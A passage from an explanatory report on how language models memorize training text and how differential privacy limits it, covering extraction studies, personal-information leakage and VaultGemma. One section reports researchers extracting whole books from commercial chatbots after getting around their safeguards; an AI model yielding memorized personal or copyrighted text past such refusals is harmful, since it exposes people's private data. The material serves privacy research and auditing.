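| 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 100,000 | Under 2 minutes |
| 10⁻²¹ | 0.38 | 10²¹ | About 32 billion years |

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count a passage as extractable if its generation probability is at least 0.001. For a 50-token passage, the model must then give nearly every correct token a high probability. It can give at most three correct tokens a probability as low as 0.1, even if it gives all the others a probability of 1.

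### Near matches

A model that writes "money— that" where the book has "money—that" fails an exact-match test, although any reader would say that it had reproduced the sentence. Researchers therefore also count near-verbatim matches. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues allow up to five edits in 50 tokens, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. They then add up the generation probabilities of all the versions within that limit.

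There are far too many qualifying versions to check one by one, and a reliable estimate from sampling would take about 100,000 outputs per passage. Their method follows only the most probable continuations at each step, which takes about as much computation as generating 20 outputs and gives a minimum for the true probability. For the *Gatsby* passage, the minimum was 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text. They also tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. Under the yes-or-no test, 0.61% were extractable. Using generation probability raised this to 1.42%, and allowing near matches as well raised it to 2.57%. The rates for articles that appeared after the model's training stayed close to zero.

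Whether a near match matters for privacy depends on the type of information. A medical history with a missing comma still discloses everything, but a phone number with one wrong digit does not disclose the real number. A tolerance of five tokens would therefore be sensible for Ines's medical notes but useless for her mobile number.

### Comparing with text the model never saw

A high generation probability doesn't prove memorization, because some text is easy to predict. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Other cases are less obvious. An earlier team had searched for short prompts that made a model produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and took success as a sign of memorization. Cooper and colleagues, in the paper that measured *The Da Vinci Code*, used the same procedure to make Llama 2 13B produce a remark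 that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made at the 2026 NBA finals. The model dates from 2023, so it could not have memorized the remark.

Their remedy is a matched comparison, which they ran on Wikipedia with OLMo 2 32B as follows.

1. They took 5,000 passages from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data ends.
2. They took another 5,000 from entries dated 2024, which the model can't have seen. These had the same source, format and length.
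3. They scored all 10,000 in the same way, by how readily the model produced the end of each passage from its beginning.
4. They chose a false-positive rate, which is the share of unseen passages that the test would wrongly label as memorized, and set the threshold to match. For a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest score among the 5,000 unseen passages.
5. They labelled a training passage as memorized only if it scored above the threshold.

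The threshold rarely flags a training passage the model hasn't memorized. If the model had no memory of the passage, its score would behave like one more score from the unseen group. All 5,001 ranks would be equally likely, so the passage would land in the top five only 5 times in 5,001, or just under 0.1% of the time.

With greedy decoding, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages when it had to produce 10 tokens. The false-positive floor, the rate at which this test flags text the model can't have memorized, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was just good guessing. With 50 tokens, the model completed only 0.74% of the training passages, but the floor fell to 0.04%. Even that came from a single match, on a passage that turned out not to be new to the model.

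The difference between short and long text is clearer with generation probability than with greedy decoding. For 10 tokens, the calibrated threshold was 0.95, so text counted as memorized only if the model was almost certain to generate it. For 50 tokens, the threshold was 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues could show memorization of 2.64% of the long endings but only 1.06% of the short ones, although the model reproduced short endings far more often. This is a problem for privacy research, because names, phone numbers and addresses are short. The digits of a phone number are harder to guess than ordinary prose, so a fair comparison would need phone numbers that the model hadn't seen.

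A score below the threshold also doesn't show that a passage wasn't memorized, because the passage may still be in the weights in a form that this prompt doesn't bring out. Researchers usually set a very low false-positive rate because they consider a false claim of memorization worse than a missed one, which makes sense for evidence in a copyright lawsuit. For someone checking whether a hospital's model has memorized patients' diagnoses, a miss is worse, and it could be reasonable to accept more false alarms.

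### Memorized but out of reach

The method needs a different form for a single book, because there is no large group of similar texts to sample. Cooper and colleagues paired four books that Meta had used to train Llama with newer books by the same authors, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They used the score of the highest-scoring passage in the newer book as the threshold, because it showed how well the model could predict prose by that author that it hadn't been trained on. They first had to remove old material from the newer books, such as the repeated quotations in *Sunrise on the Reaping* from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model could already predict well.

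For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ran from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. These probabilities are small because they cover 50 tokens, and they correspond to an average of 0.29 to 0.38 per token. Unseen prose by the same author never scored above the threshold. Using each book's own threshold, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. With thresholds 100,000 times higher, the first three figures fell to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%. The strength of the evidence therefore varies within each of these books, and a sizeable part of each scored only a little above its threshold. Matching by author is also imperfect, because a newer book that happens to be less predictable would set the threshold too low.

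A model can therefore memorize a text that nobody can extract. With an average probability of 0.38 per token, the model predicts the passage far better than it would without having read it, but to reproduce the passage it must get 50 tokens in a row right. At a thousand attempts a second, reaching a 95% chance of success would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. So Cooper and colleagues reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that clears the threshold and that the model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts, allowing near matches raises the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that qualifies from 12.3% to 18.7%.

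Length protects a page of prose from being reproduced word for word much more than it protects a short identifier. If a model gave each of the four tokens in Ines's mobile number a probability of 0.38, the whole number would have a generation probability of about 0.02 and would appear on average once in 48 attempts. Someone who didn't already know the number would have to work out which of the 48 answers was right, but that is much easier than sampling until the model reproduced a whole page at the same probability per token, which would take longer than the age of the universe.

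Text may also be "out of reach" only for one model under one kind of prompt. Further training can make a chatbot reproduce text from its earlier training that it normally doesn't. Cooper cites experiments in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on other data and then recovered passages of *New York Times* articles.

### Books from commercial chatbots

Researchers can calculate every probability for models with public weights, but commercial systems show only their answers and have safeguards meant to stop them from reciting copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts in August and September 2025 to recover whole books from four such systems, all of which their makers have since replaced. The researchers counted only long stretches of near-verbatim text. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's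 Stone* with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. They had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok.

*Harry Potter* was an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that earlier work had found Llama to have heavily memorized, and most experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. Claude produced at least 94% of each of four books, two copyrighted and two older. The settings differed between systems, so the percentages can't be used to rank the companies. But the results show that controls on a model's answers can fail even when its weights are private. A determined user may therefore get past refusals meant to protect personal information.

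### Two studies of personal information

Unlike books, which are long, famous and often copied, most personal information is short and obscure. Two 2026 studies of email addresses and phone numbers seem to contradict each other.

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) searched the Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia models, for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They checked 1,750 results by hand and kept 483 genuine items. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded each item. Pythia-6.9b, the largest model they tested, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly.

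Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested the mGPT models on email addresses and phone numbers from web pages in 32 languages. They also measured how much of the answer the prompt already contained. This overlap is the length of the longest string of characters that the prompt and the answer share, divided by the length of the answer. If a page names Ines Halvorsen before giving her address as ines.halvorsen@gmail.com, a model can guess most of the address without having seen it. If a page gives a fax number just before a phone number, the two may differ by a single digit.

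| | Subramani and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
| Prompt | Up to 80 preceding tokens | 100 preceding tokens |
| Email addresses completed | 19.6% | 1.1% |
| Phone numbers completed | About 4% | 0.2% |
| Allowance for clues in the prompt | None | Results at each level of overlap |

Luo and colleagues found that the email addresses the largest model completed had an average overlap of 0.90 with the prompt, compared with 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among items with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero in every language. The models also completed addresses they had never seen if the prompt contained strong enough clues. Given only a person's name, they found the right email address at most 0.06% of the time, mostly by guessing a Gmail address in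 a common format.

The Pythia result measures how often the model supplies a real person's details when given the surrounding text. This rate matters in practice because someone whose address appears in an answer may not care whether the model remembered it or guessed it. But the study has no comparison with unseen addresses, so it can't show how much of the 13.6% came from memorization. Its estimate for phone numbers is also based on only six successes.

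The mGPT result is better evidence about causes, but its strict filter throws out some high-overlap addresses that may be memorized as well as guessable. Comparing seen and unseen addresses at the same overlap would be fairer. Luo and colleagues come close to this by showing that the models' probabilities rise with overlap in much the same way for both groups.

Even so, clues can't explain the gap between the studies. Before any filtering, mGPT completed about 1% of email addresses and Pythia nearly 20%. Much of the difference must come from the models and their training data. The mGPT models were trained on dozens of languages. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which is largely English and includes emails from the energy company Enron, where the same addresses probably recur many times.

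*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence against a purely clue-based explanation. The study translated English passages from the Pile that lead up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle into French, Italian, Spanish and German. Models with multilingual training recovered fewer items from the translations than from the English originals: up to 91% as many handles, 69% as many email addresses and 29% as many phone numbers. Rewording the passages in English reduced recovery more than translating them did, cutting the number of handles and email addresses to between a quarter and a third of the number recovered from the originals.

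Translation leaves names unchanged, so a model could still guess an address from them, and the study has no unseen items for comparison either. But the phone number results are hard to explain by clues in the prompts. GPT-J, a model trained mainly on English, correctly completed 495 of the 3,000 numbers from the English prompts but only 18 from the French ones, although it produced more than 1,500 phone numbers in reply to the French. Digits are the same in both languages, so translation should have made little difference if the model had been copying most of them from a nearby fax number. GPT-J more likely memorized many of these numbers along with the English words around them.

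So both studies can be right about their own models. Clues inflate the results for email addresses, though nobody has measured by how much for Pythia, and some models do memorize phone numbers and addresses outright.

### Repetition and size

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how many times a secret must appear in the training data before a model outputs it. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data, with between 1 and 50 copies of each, and trained four small models for three passes through the data. Then they prompted each model with the text that came before each secret.

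One experiment tested Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 secrets at every level of repetition. The model produced none of them after one copy, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty. Other models followed a similar curve but needed different numbers of copies. Llama 3.2 1B went from 16% at five copies to 64% at ten and 95% at twenty. Gemma 3 1B was still near zero at ten copies and reached 62% at fifty. VaultGemma, whose developers used differential privacy in its main round of training, was slower still. A rule such as "remove anything that appears more than ten times" would therefore be far too lax for one model and stricter than necessary for another.

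The usual memorization scores were poor predictors of which secrets a model would disclose. Given one secret that a model had produced and one that it hadn't, Noor and colleagues' best score ranked the pair correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An auditor who wants to know which patients are exposed therefore has to try extracting their details rather than rely on these scores.

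A study of real hospital records casts doubt on how well repetition predicts memorization. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. How often a name occurred in the summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent items, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers made each training update about ten times larger.

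These findings conflict less than they seem to. An explained share of 24% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49, which is moderate. The researchers also fitted a straight line, which would describe Noor and colleagues' steep curves badly. The tasks also differed, because Noor and colleagues trained models to supply the missing address or number, whereas the names in the hospital records appeared only in the material the model read, never in the plans it learned to write. Repetition seems to matter most where training rewards the model for predicting the repeated text. Szep and colleagues suggest much the same when they point to context and usefulness for the task.

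Extraction can rise sharply with model size. The smallest Pythia model that Subramani and colleagues tested, with 160 million weights, completed 2.7% of the personal items, a fifth of the share completed by the 6.9-billion-weight model. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues extracted 240 passages of *The Great Gatsby* from Llama 2 7B and 4,324 from Llama 2 70B. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) also found that extraction rises with both model size and repetition. Larger models also guess better, so in studies that don't use unseen text for comparison, some of the growth will come from better guessing rather than memory. Guessing has little effect on the *Gatsby* figures because the passages are long.

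### Why retention doesn't follow sensitivity

How strongly a model memorizes a text doesn't depend on how private the text is, because the training calculation doesn't include the harm someone could do with the information. Training treats a patient's diagnosis and a shop's opening hours the same way, though the opening hours probably appear on more pages.

That difference often works in people's favour. Ines's job title may appear on the shipping firm's website, in press releases and in trade fair programmes, while her epilepsy appears in one post on a patients' forum. A model would probably retain the job title best, which also needs the least protection. Stout argues more generally that models mostly memorize details that websites have copied many times, so the people at risk are public figures, academics and journalists rather than private individuals. This is a reasonable description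 of the average case, but Stout defines memorization as text that a model reproduces, which excludes the faint traces that Cooper and colleagues measured. The Pythia experiments of Eichin and colleagues also show that models sometimes retain passages that appear only a few times in their training data.

The pattern can also reverse. If Ines told her story to a charity and sixty other sites copied the article, the diagnosis could become the best-memorized fact about her, and a sensitivity grade would not prevent it. Posting a victim's home address on dozens of forums has the same effect. Hospital records may be worse, since patients with serious or chronic illnesses return more often and leave more records. If a hospital trains a model to generate text from those records, repetition will tend to expose the sickest patients most. Stout recommends removing duplicate documents to reduce memorization,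 but this would not help these patients much, because each record is a different text containing the same name.

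## Giving some training data more protection than other data

Ordinary training does not depend on how private a text is. Developers can limit how much any single text affects the model, mainly through differential privacy. The standard form protects a post on a patients' forum and a shop's opening hours equally. Because this protection also makes the model learn less from harmless text, researchers have looked for ways to protect some data more than the rest.

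### What ε bounds

Suppose a developer could train a model on two collections of text that differ only in whether they include Ines Halvorsen's forum post about her epilepsy. Training involves random choices, so either collection could lead to many different models. Differential privacy requires every possible result to be almost as likely with the post as without it. Formally, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

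P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every set S of possible models, and for every two collections D and D′ that differ in one unit of data. The number e is about 2.718. The privacy budget, ε, sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit doesn't hold.

This inequality also limits what anyone can work out by examining the finished model. Suppose an attacker initially believes there is an even chance that Ines's post was in the training data. Ignoring δ, examining the model can raise that estimate to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

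| Privacy budget ε | e^ε | Highest estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 50.2% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | 99.99999% |

Experiments with language models commonly use budgets between 1 and 16. At 8 or above, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The bound describes the worst case, so actual leakage may be far lower, but evidence of that has to come from testing the model.

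Differential privacy also doesn't prevent inference, so a model could still work out Ines's diagnosis from her calendar.

### Clipping and noise

To meet the definition, a developer has to know the most that one unit of data could change the result. Nobody has a practical way to calculate this maximum influence precisely for a large neural network. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that the standard algorithm, DP-SGD, therefore imposes a limit on it.

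1. The program draws a random batch of examples from the training data.
2. For each example separately, it calculates the change to the weights that would make the model predict that example better. This change, g, is a list of numbers, one per weight, and has an overall length, ‖g‖.
3. It clips the change. If the length is more than a fixed limit c, the program shrinks the whole list until its length is c.
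4. It adds up the clipped changes and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × c, where σ sets its strength.
5. It divides the total by the number of examples, b, and applies the result to the weights.

In symbols, the change applied at each step is

(1/b) × [ Σ g × min(1, c/‖g‖) + noise ]

Suppose c is 1 and σ is 0.6. If one example pushes a weight up by 0.01, the noise hides the push. If 10,000 examples in the batch each push that weight up by 0.01, their total is 100, and noise of about 0.6 hardly matters. The model can therefore learn what many examples have in common, such as grammar, while learning very little from any one of them.

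Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget. Accounting software adds up the privacy loss over all of training, and the developer chooses σ to keep the total within the target ε.

The algorithm needs much more memory and time than ordinary training because it has to handle each example's change separately. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* also objects that the algorithm protects the weights, although most users see only a model's answers. This objection is reasonable for a commercial chatbot with private weights, but not for a model whose weights are public.

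### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights. It was then the largest open model trained entirely with differential privacy. Google trained it on the same data as its Gemma 2 27B model, about 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text, in batches of roughly 518,000 sequences. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would otherwise use. Private training adds noise at each step, and the amount doesn't depend on batch size, so a larger batch reduces its effect.

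The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The developers then ran the standard 50-token memorization test on about a million passages from the training data. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), they detected no memorization, even when they counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10% as matches. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorized a detectable amount.

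The model's abilities suffered. The technical report compares it with Gemma 3 1B, which the report treats as the non-private counterpart, and with GPT-2, a model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
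| Everyday social situations (SIQA) | 46.16 | 49.28 | Not reported |

VaultGemma came close to Gemma 3 on questions about social situations, which require general knowledge found in many texts. It did worst on trivia, which requires particular facts that may appear in only a few places. Some of the gap comes from Gemma 3 being a newer design that Google trained on different data, but the trivia score is so low that differential privacy probably caused most of the gap.

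No larger model of this kind seems to have followed. When Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues studied a model of this kind in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026), they used VaultGemma. Other researchers apply differential privacy only in fine-tuning. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this with a code-completion model.

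### Secrets that appear in many documents

The guarantee covers one privacy unit at a time, and Brown and colleagues object that secrets rarely stay inside one unit. Developers have defined the unit as a word, a sentence, a document or everything that one person wrote. A word or a sentence is too small to contain most secrets. Protecting everything Ines wrote would be better, but it wouldn't cover what her colleagues wrote about her. Brown and colleagues found an Enron email in which an employee gave a colleague his wife's social security number. Protecting everything the wife wrote would not have covered that email.

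If a secret appears in k units, the guarantee for it weakens from ε to kε. VaultGemma's training data includes some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Seven copies raise the budget for a one-page document from 2 to 14, so the document's presence could change the probability of an output by a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. If sixty websites had copied an article about Ines's epilepsy, the budget would be 120, which is too large to provide meaningful protection.

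A fact that appears in sixty places may still be sensitive. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no number of people beyond which shared information stops being sensitive. Their example is the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents that more than 300 journalists discussed among themselves in confidential messages for over a year before publishing anything.

Google's Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. They also say that protecting all of one user's data would be better where it is clear which data belongs to whom. This is seldom clear for text from the open web.

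Google's memorization test was unlikely to reveal this weakness because it drew passages at random, and most passages occur only once. Diwan, Wang and Alabi therefore tested 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile (*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*). VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%.

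Google hasn't published VaultGemma's training data, so Diwan and colleagues couldn't confirm that these passages were in it. They also had no comparison with text the model hadn't seen. But one of their examples is hard to explain by guessing. Given the first half of a hash, a 40-character code that software calculates from a file, VaultGemma produced the other half. The chance of guessing those 20 characters correctly is about one in 10²⁴.

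The test supports Brown and colleagues' objection that repetition weakens the protection. It is weaker evidence about private facts, because text that appears many times in the Pile is often harmless. Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 short prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of the answers contained details of real people, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had memorized them.

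A strict privacy budget can sometimes keep a model from learning even a repeated fact. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, repeating each between 1 and 60 times in every pass through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an ε of 30 it needed 60 repetitions, and with an ε of 13 or less it learned none. VaultGemma also has an ε below 13 but still reproduces repeated passages, probably because its very large batches dilute the noise. The number of repetitions a model needs to learn something therefore depends on how the developer trains it as well as on ε.

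### Protecting only the marked tokens

A developer can limit how much differential privacy reduces a model's performance by applying it only to sensitive data. *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2021) does this token by token. A rule marks each token as sensitive or not. The program trains normally on the unmarked tokens and applies clipping and noise to the marked ones. It also adds noise to the model's running summary of the text, since a marked token would otherwise influence everything after it.

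Under this guarantee, a collection containing "My ID is 123" must produce nearly the same range of models as one containing "My ID is 456". The guarantee does not require this for "Hello there" and "Hi there", which contain nothing sensitive.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia articles with every digit marked as sensitive, which covered 2.8% of the tokens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each point, so lower is better. Perplexity was 61 without protection, 306 with ordinary differential privacy and 160 with selective protection, at an ε of about 4.9 for both private methods. Selective protection helped less on simulated customer service conversations, where 18.3% of the tokens were sensitive. Perplexity there was 3.1 without protection, 11.8 with ordinary differential privacy and 10.4 with selective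 protection. These were small models of an older design, but the benefit should shrink for any model as the sensitive share grows, and that share could be large in hospital records.

The marks don't indicate degrees of sensitivity, so this scheme is binary, although it works at a very fine scale. A developer could in principle give a diagnosis a smaller privacy budget than a phone number, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

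Training datasets are too large to mark by hand, so a program has to mark the sensitive parts. Shi and colleagues used a digit detector and simple patterns for names, addresses and order numbers. A developer today could use a trained detector such as Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI released in April 2026 to find and mask personal information. Such a detector would mark an address more reliably than a sentence like "I've had to stop driving since it happened", which could reveal Ines's epilepsy without naming it.

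If the detector misses a secret, the guarantee doesn't cover it. Shi and colleagues simulated this by planting "My ID is 341752" in the training text ten times and letting the detector overlook the number. They compared selective protection with blanking out every detected digit. Selective protection hid the missed number better while the models were still mediocre at predicting text, but both models had memorized it by the time they predicted text well.

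### Public text and private text

A simpler approach is to sort the training data by source. The developer trains normally on public text, then fine-tunes on private text with differential privacy. In effect, public text has an unlimited privacy budget and private text has a limited one. Much of what researchers call private training for language models works this way, because a model that has already learned the language from public text needs to learn much less from the noisy steps.

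In this arrangement, whoever sorts the collections assigns the grades. Private texts in the public part get no protection, and there are probably many. Brown and colleagues point out that people publish others' home addresses to harm them, and that some users make posts public by accident. Other people delete a page after a training collection has copied it. The *VaultGemma* report adds that calling such a model "private" may create a false sense of security, because private fine-tuning doesn't remove anything the model memorized earlier.

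Brown and colleagues would tighten the sorting rule by training general models only on text that its writers meant for the whole public. A copy of the model could then learn from one person's private data, if only that person uses the copy. Nobody would need to grade private text, but someone would still have to judge which publicly available text was meant for everyone. Ines's forum post, for example, is on the open web, but she probably wrote it for other patients.

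### A budget for each person

Heterogeneous differential privacy gives each person their own ε. Someone who worries about their data can have an ε of 0.01, and someone who doesn't can have an ε of 1. A program calculating an average can give less weight to the data of people with a small ε, so that the same amount of noise hides them better. A program training a model could clip the gradients from their examples to a smaller norm or sample their examples less often.

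The obvious approach is to let people set their own budgets, for example through a setting in an app or in return for payment. Most will never change the setting, so the developer's default will determine their protection. With text from the web, there is usually nobody to ask. If Ines's cousin posted about Ines's seizures, the post would follow the cousin's budget, not Ines's.

Cyffers and Ziani (2026), in *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, examine how much individual budgets improve accuracy. Earlier research compared them with a method that gives everyone the strictest budget anyone asked for, which Cyffers and Ziani consider too easy a comparison. Instead, they propose comparing against a simple threshold method that drops the data of everyone whose budget is below a chosen level and protects the remaining data equally at that level.

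Suppose that 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question and a researcher wants to estimate the share who say yes. Of these people, 900 have a budget of 1 and 100 have a budget of 0.01. For n people who all have the same budget ε, the mean-squared error, which is the average of the squared distance from the truth, is at worst

1/(4n) + 2/(nε)²

The term 1/(4n) comes from asking a limited number of people, and 2/(nε)² comes from the noise. If everyone gets the strictest budget, the error is 1/4,000 + 2/100 = 0.02025. If the researcher drops the 100 people who require that budget, the error is 1/3,600 + 2/810,000, or about 0.000280.

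With individual budgets, the best method of the kind Cyffers and Ziani study weights each person in proportion to their budget, up to a cap that makes no difference here. The noise then depends on the sum of the budgets, which is 900 × 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 901. The error is 900.01/(4 × 901²) + 2/901², which is also about 0.000280.

| Method | Mean-squared error | Typical error in the estimated share |
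|---|---|---|
| Strictest budget for all 1,000 | 0.02025 | 14 percentage points |
| Threshold: drop 100, ε = 1 for the other 900 | 0.0002802 | 1.7 percentage points |
| Individual budgets | 0.0002796 | 1.7 percentage points |

The threshold reduces the error about 72-fold compared with the strictest budget. Individual budgets reduce it by a further 0.2%. Cyffers and Ziani add that a threshold is easier to audit, explain and adjust when people join or leave. Anyone with a budget above the threshold gets the threshold's protection, which may be more than they asked for.

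### When individual budgets do better

The threshold doesn't always come so close. Cyffers and Ziani prove limits on how far it can fall behind.

With public data and one group of private data, the threshold's error is at most twice that of the best method. If the public data alone gives an error of a and the private data alone gives an error of b, the best combination of the two gives ab/(a + b). That is at least half of the smaller of a and b, so using only the better source at most doubles the error. The factor approaches two only when the sources are almost equally informative. It is about 1.95 with 10,000 people at an ε of 0.001 and 12 public records, and it falls quickly towards 1 as the sources become less equal.

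With two groups that both need noise, the factor is at most four, about the gain from having four times as much data. With more levels, no fixed limit holds in every case. The worst-case factor grows with the square of the number of levels, m, until m reaches roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of people.

To show that such cases exist, Cyffers and Ziani halve the budget at each level while doubling the number of people. One person has a budget of 1, two people have 1/2, four have 1/4, and so on. With ten levels there are 1,023 people. Wherever the researcher sets the threshold, the number of people kept times their shared budget is less than 2. With individual budgets, the corresponding total is the sum of everyone's budgets, which is 10, and the error is at least 20 times smaller.

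These calculations suggest a quick check before building a graded system. One can multiply each possible threshold by the number of people who would remain, then compare the largest product with the sum of all the budgets. In the survey of 1,000 people, the figures are 900 and 901, so grading would add almost nothing. In the case with ten levels, they are about 2 and 10, so grading could add much more.

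### Who disappears from the data

The error formulas assume that a person's privacy budget is unrelated to their data. Cyffers and Ziani state this assumption and don't address cases where the two are related, for which earlier research had found strong impossibility results. But people with something to hide have more reason to ask for strict protection, so budgets and data are often related in practice.

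Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever been treated for depression. Of the 900 people with a budget of 1, 10% say yes, and of the 100 strict people, 50% do. The true share is (90 + 50)/1,000 = 14%. If the researcher drops the strict people, the estimate will be around 10%. That 4-point error is more than twice the typical error in the table, and a larger survey with the same mixture wouldn't reduce it.

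Individual budgets barely help. The 100 strict people make up a tenth of the survey but get 1/901 of the weight, or about 0.1%, so the estimate is 10.04%. The researcher can't study them separately either, because for 100 people at an ε of 0.01, the noise would typically be larger than the whole range from 0% to 100%. A budget of 0.01 protects people by making sure that they hardly affect the result, so no method can respect it and also represent them well.

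The equivalent for a language model would be to learn little about the lives of the people who most wanted privacy. If patients with a stigmatised illness chose strict privacy budgets, a model trained on health forums would learn mostly from everyone else and might give those patients worse answers. Giving everyone the same moderate budget by default would represent these patients better but would override what some of them asked for.

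### Why the grades can't be secret

A strict privacy budget can itself reveal sensitive information. If a hospital gives a strict budget to every patient with HIV, anyone who sees the budgets could work out who has HIV. The hospital might therefore want differential privacy to protect the budgets as well as the data.

Cyffers and Ziani show that having different budgets loses its benefit if the guarantee must hold when someone changes both a person's data and their budget. Any two collections that differ in one person's record can be compared through a third, in which that person has the strictest budget anyone has, ε*. Moving from the first collection to the third can change the output probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε*, because the strict budget applies to that change. The same bound applies to moving from the third to the second, so the output probabilities for the two original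 collections can differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε*), apart from δ.

Everyone's effective budget is then at most twice the strictest one. In the survey of 1,000 people, that limit is 0.02, so the 900 who would have accepted a budget of 1 must get almost as much protection as the 100 who wanted 0.01. This holds for any differentially private method, including those used to train language models.

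Researchers who use individual budgets avoid the problem by setting the budgets separately from the data and excluding them from the guarantee. An organisation that does this should not base budgets on the fact it wants to hide. The hospital could give all its patients the same strict budget, though it would then learn less from the harmless records.

### From averages to language models

Cyffers and Ziani prove their results for averages. The results are relevant to training with clipping and noise because each training step averages the changes computed from each example. But a more accurate average at each step doesn't guarantee a better model at the end. Nobody yet knows the best way to use individual budgets even for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Cyffers and Ziani conjecture that thresholds will also work well for problems other than averaging.

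Dropping the data with the strictest privacy requirements may harm a language model more than a survey. A survey that estimates one number does nearly as well with 900 people as with 1,000. A language model has to learn millions of separate facts, and some may occur only in the data that a threshold would remove. Dropping the strictest tenth of a collection could leave the model's average quality unchanged but remove nearly everything it would have learned about a rare disease. Individual budgets might not help, because a very small budget would also keep the model from learning those facts.

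### More false statements

A privately trained model knows less, and Ramesh and colleagues found that it also states more falsehoods. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI products and related topics, chosen so that the model would know little about most of them beforehand. They gave the model each title and asked for an article. An automatic measure called FactScore split the result into claims and checked what percentage the real article supported.

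The model scored 37.7 without differential privacy, 33.8 with an ε of 16 and 31.6 with an ε of 8. The original GPT-J, which had not seen the articles, scored 32.9, so fine-tuning with an ε of 8 did not improve the score on these topics. The difference between no protection and an ε of 16 was not statistically significant on this set of articles, but it was on a larger set about science (56.1 and 53.6). On 30 of the AI topics, human judges also found more unsupported claims with an ε of 16 than without differential privacy.

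VaultGemma showed a larger effect. It scored 39.5 on the science articles, while Gemma 2 2B, trained on the same data, scored 50.3. GPT-2, which came out before any of those articles existed, scored 39.1.

Noise probably causes this by flattening the model's predictions. Private training gives the right token less probability than ordinary training does and gives more to other tokens, some of them wrong. In fine-tuning, this hurt the model on new facts but not on what it already knew, and a method that allocates the noise adaptively didn't help.

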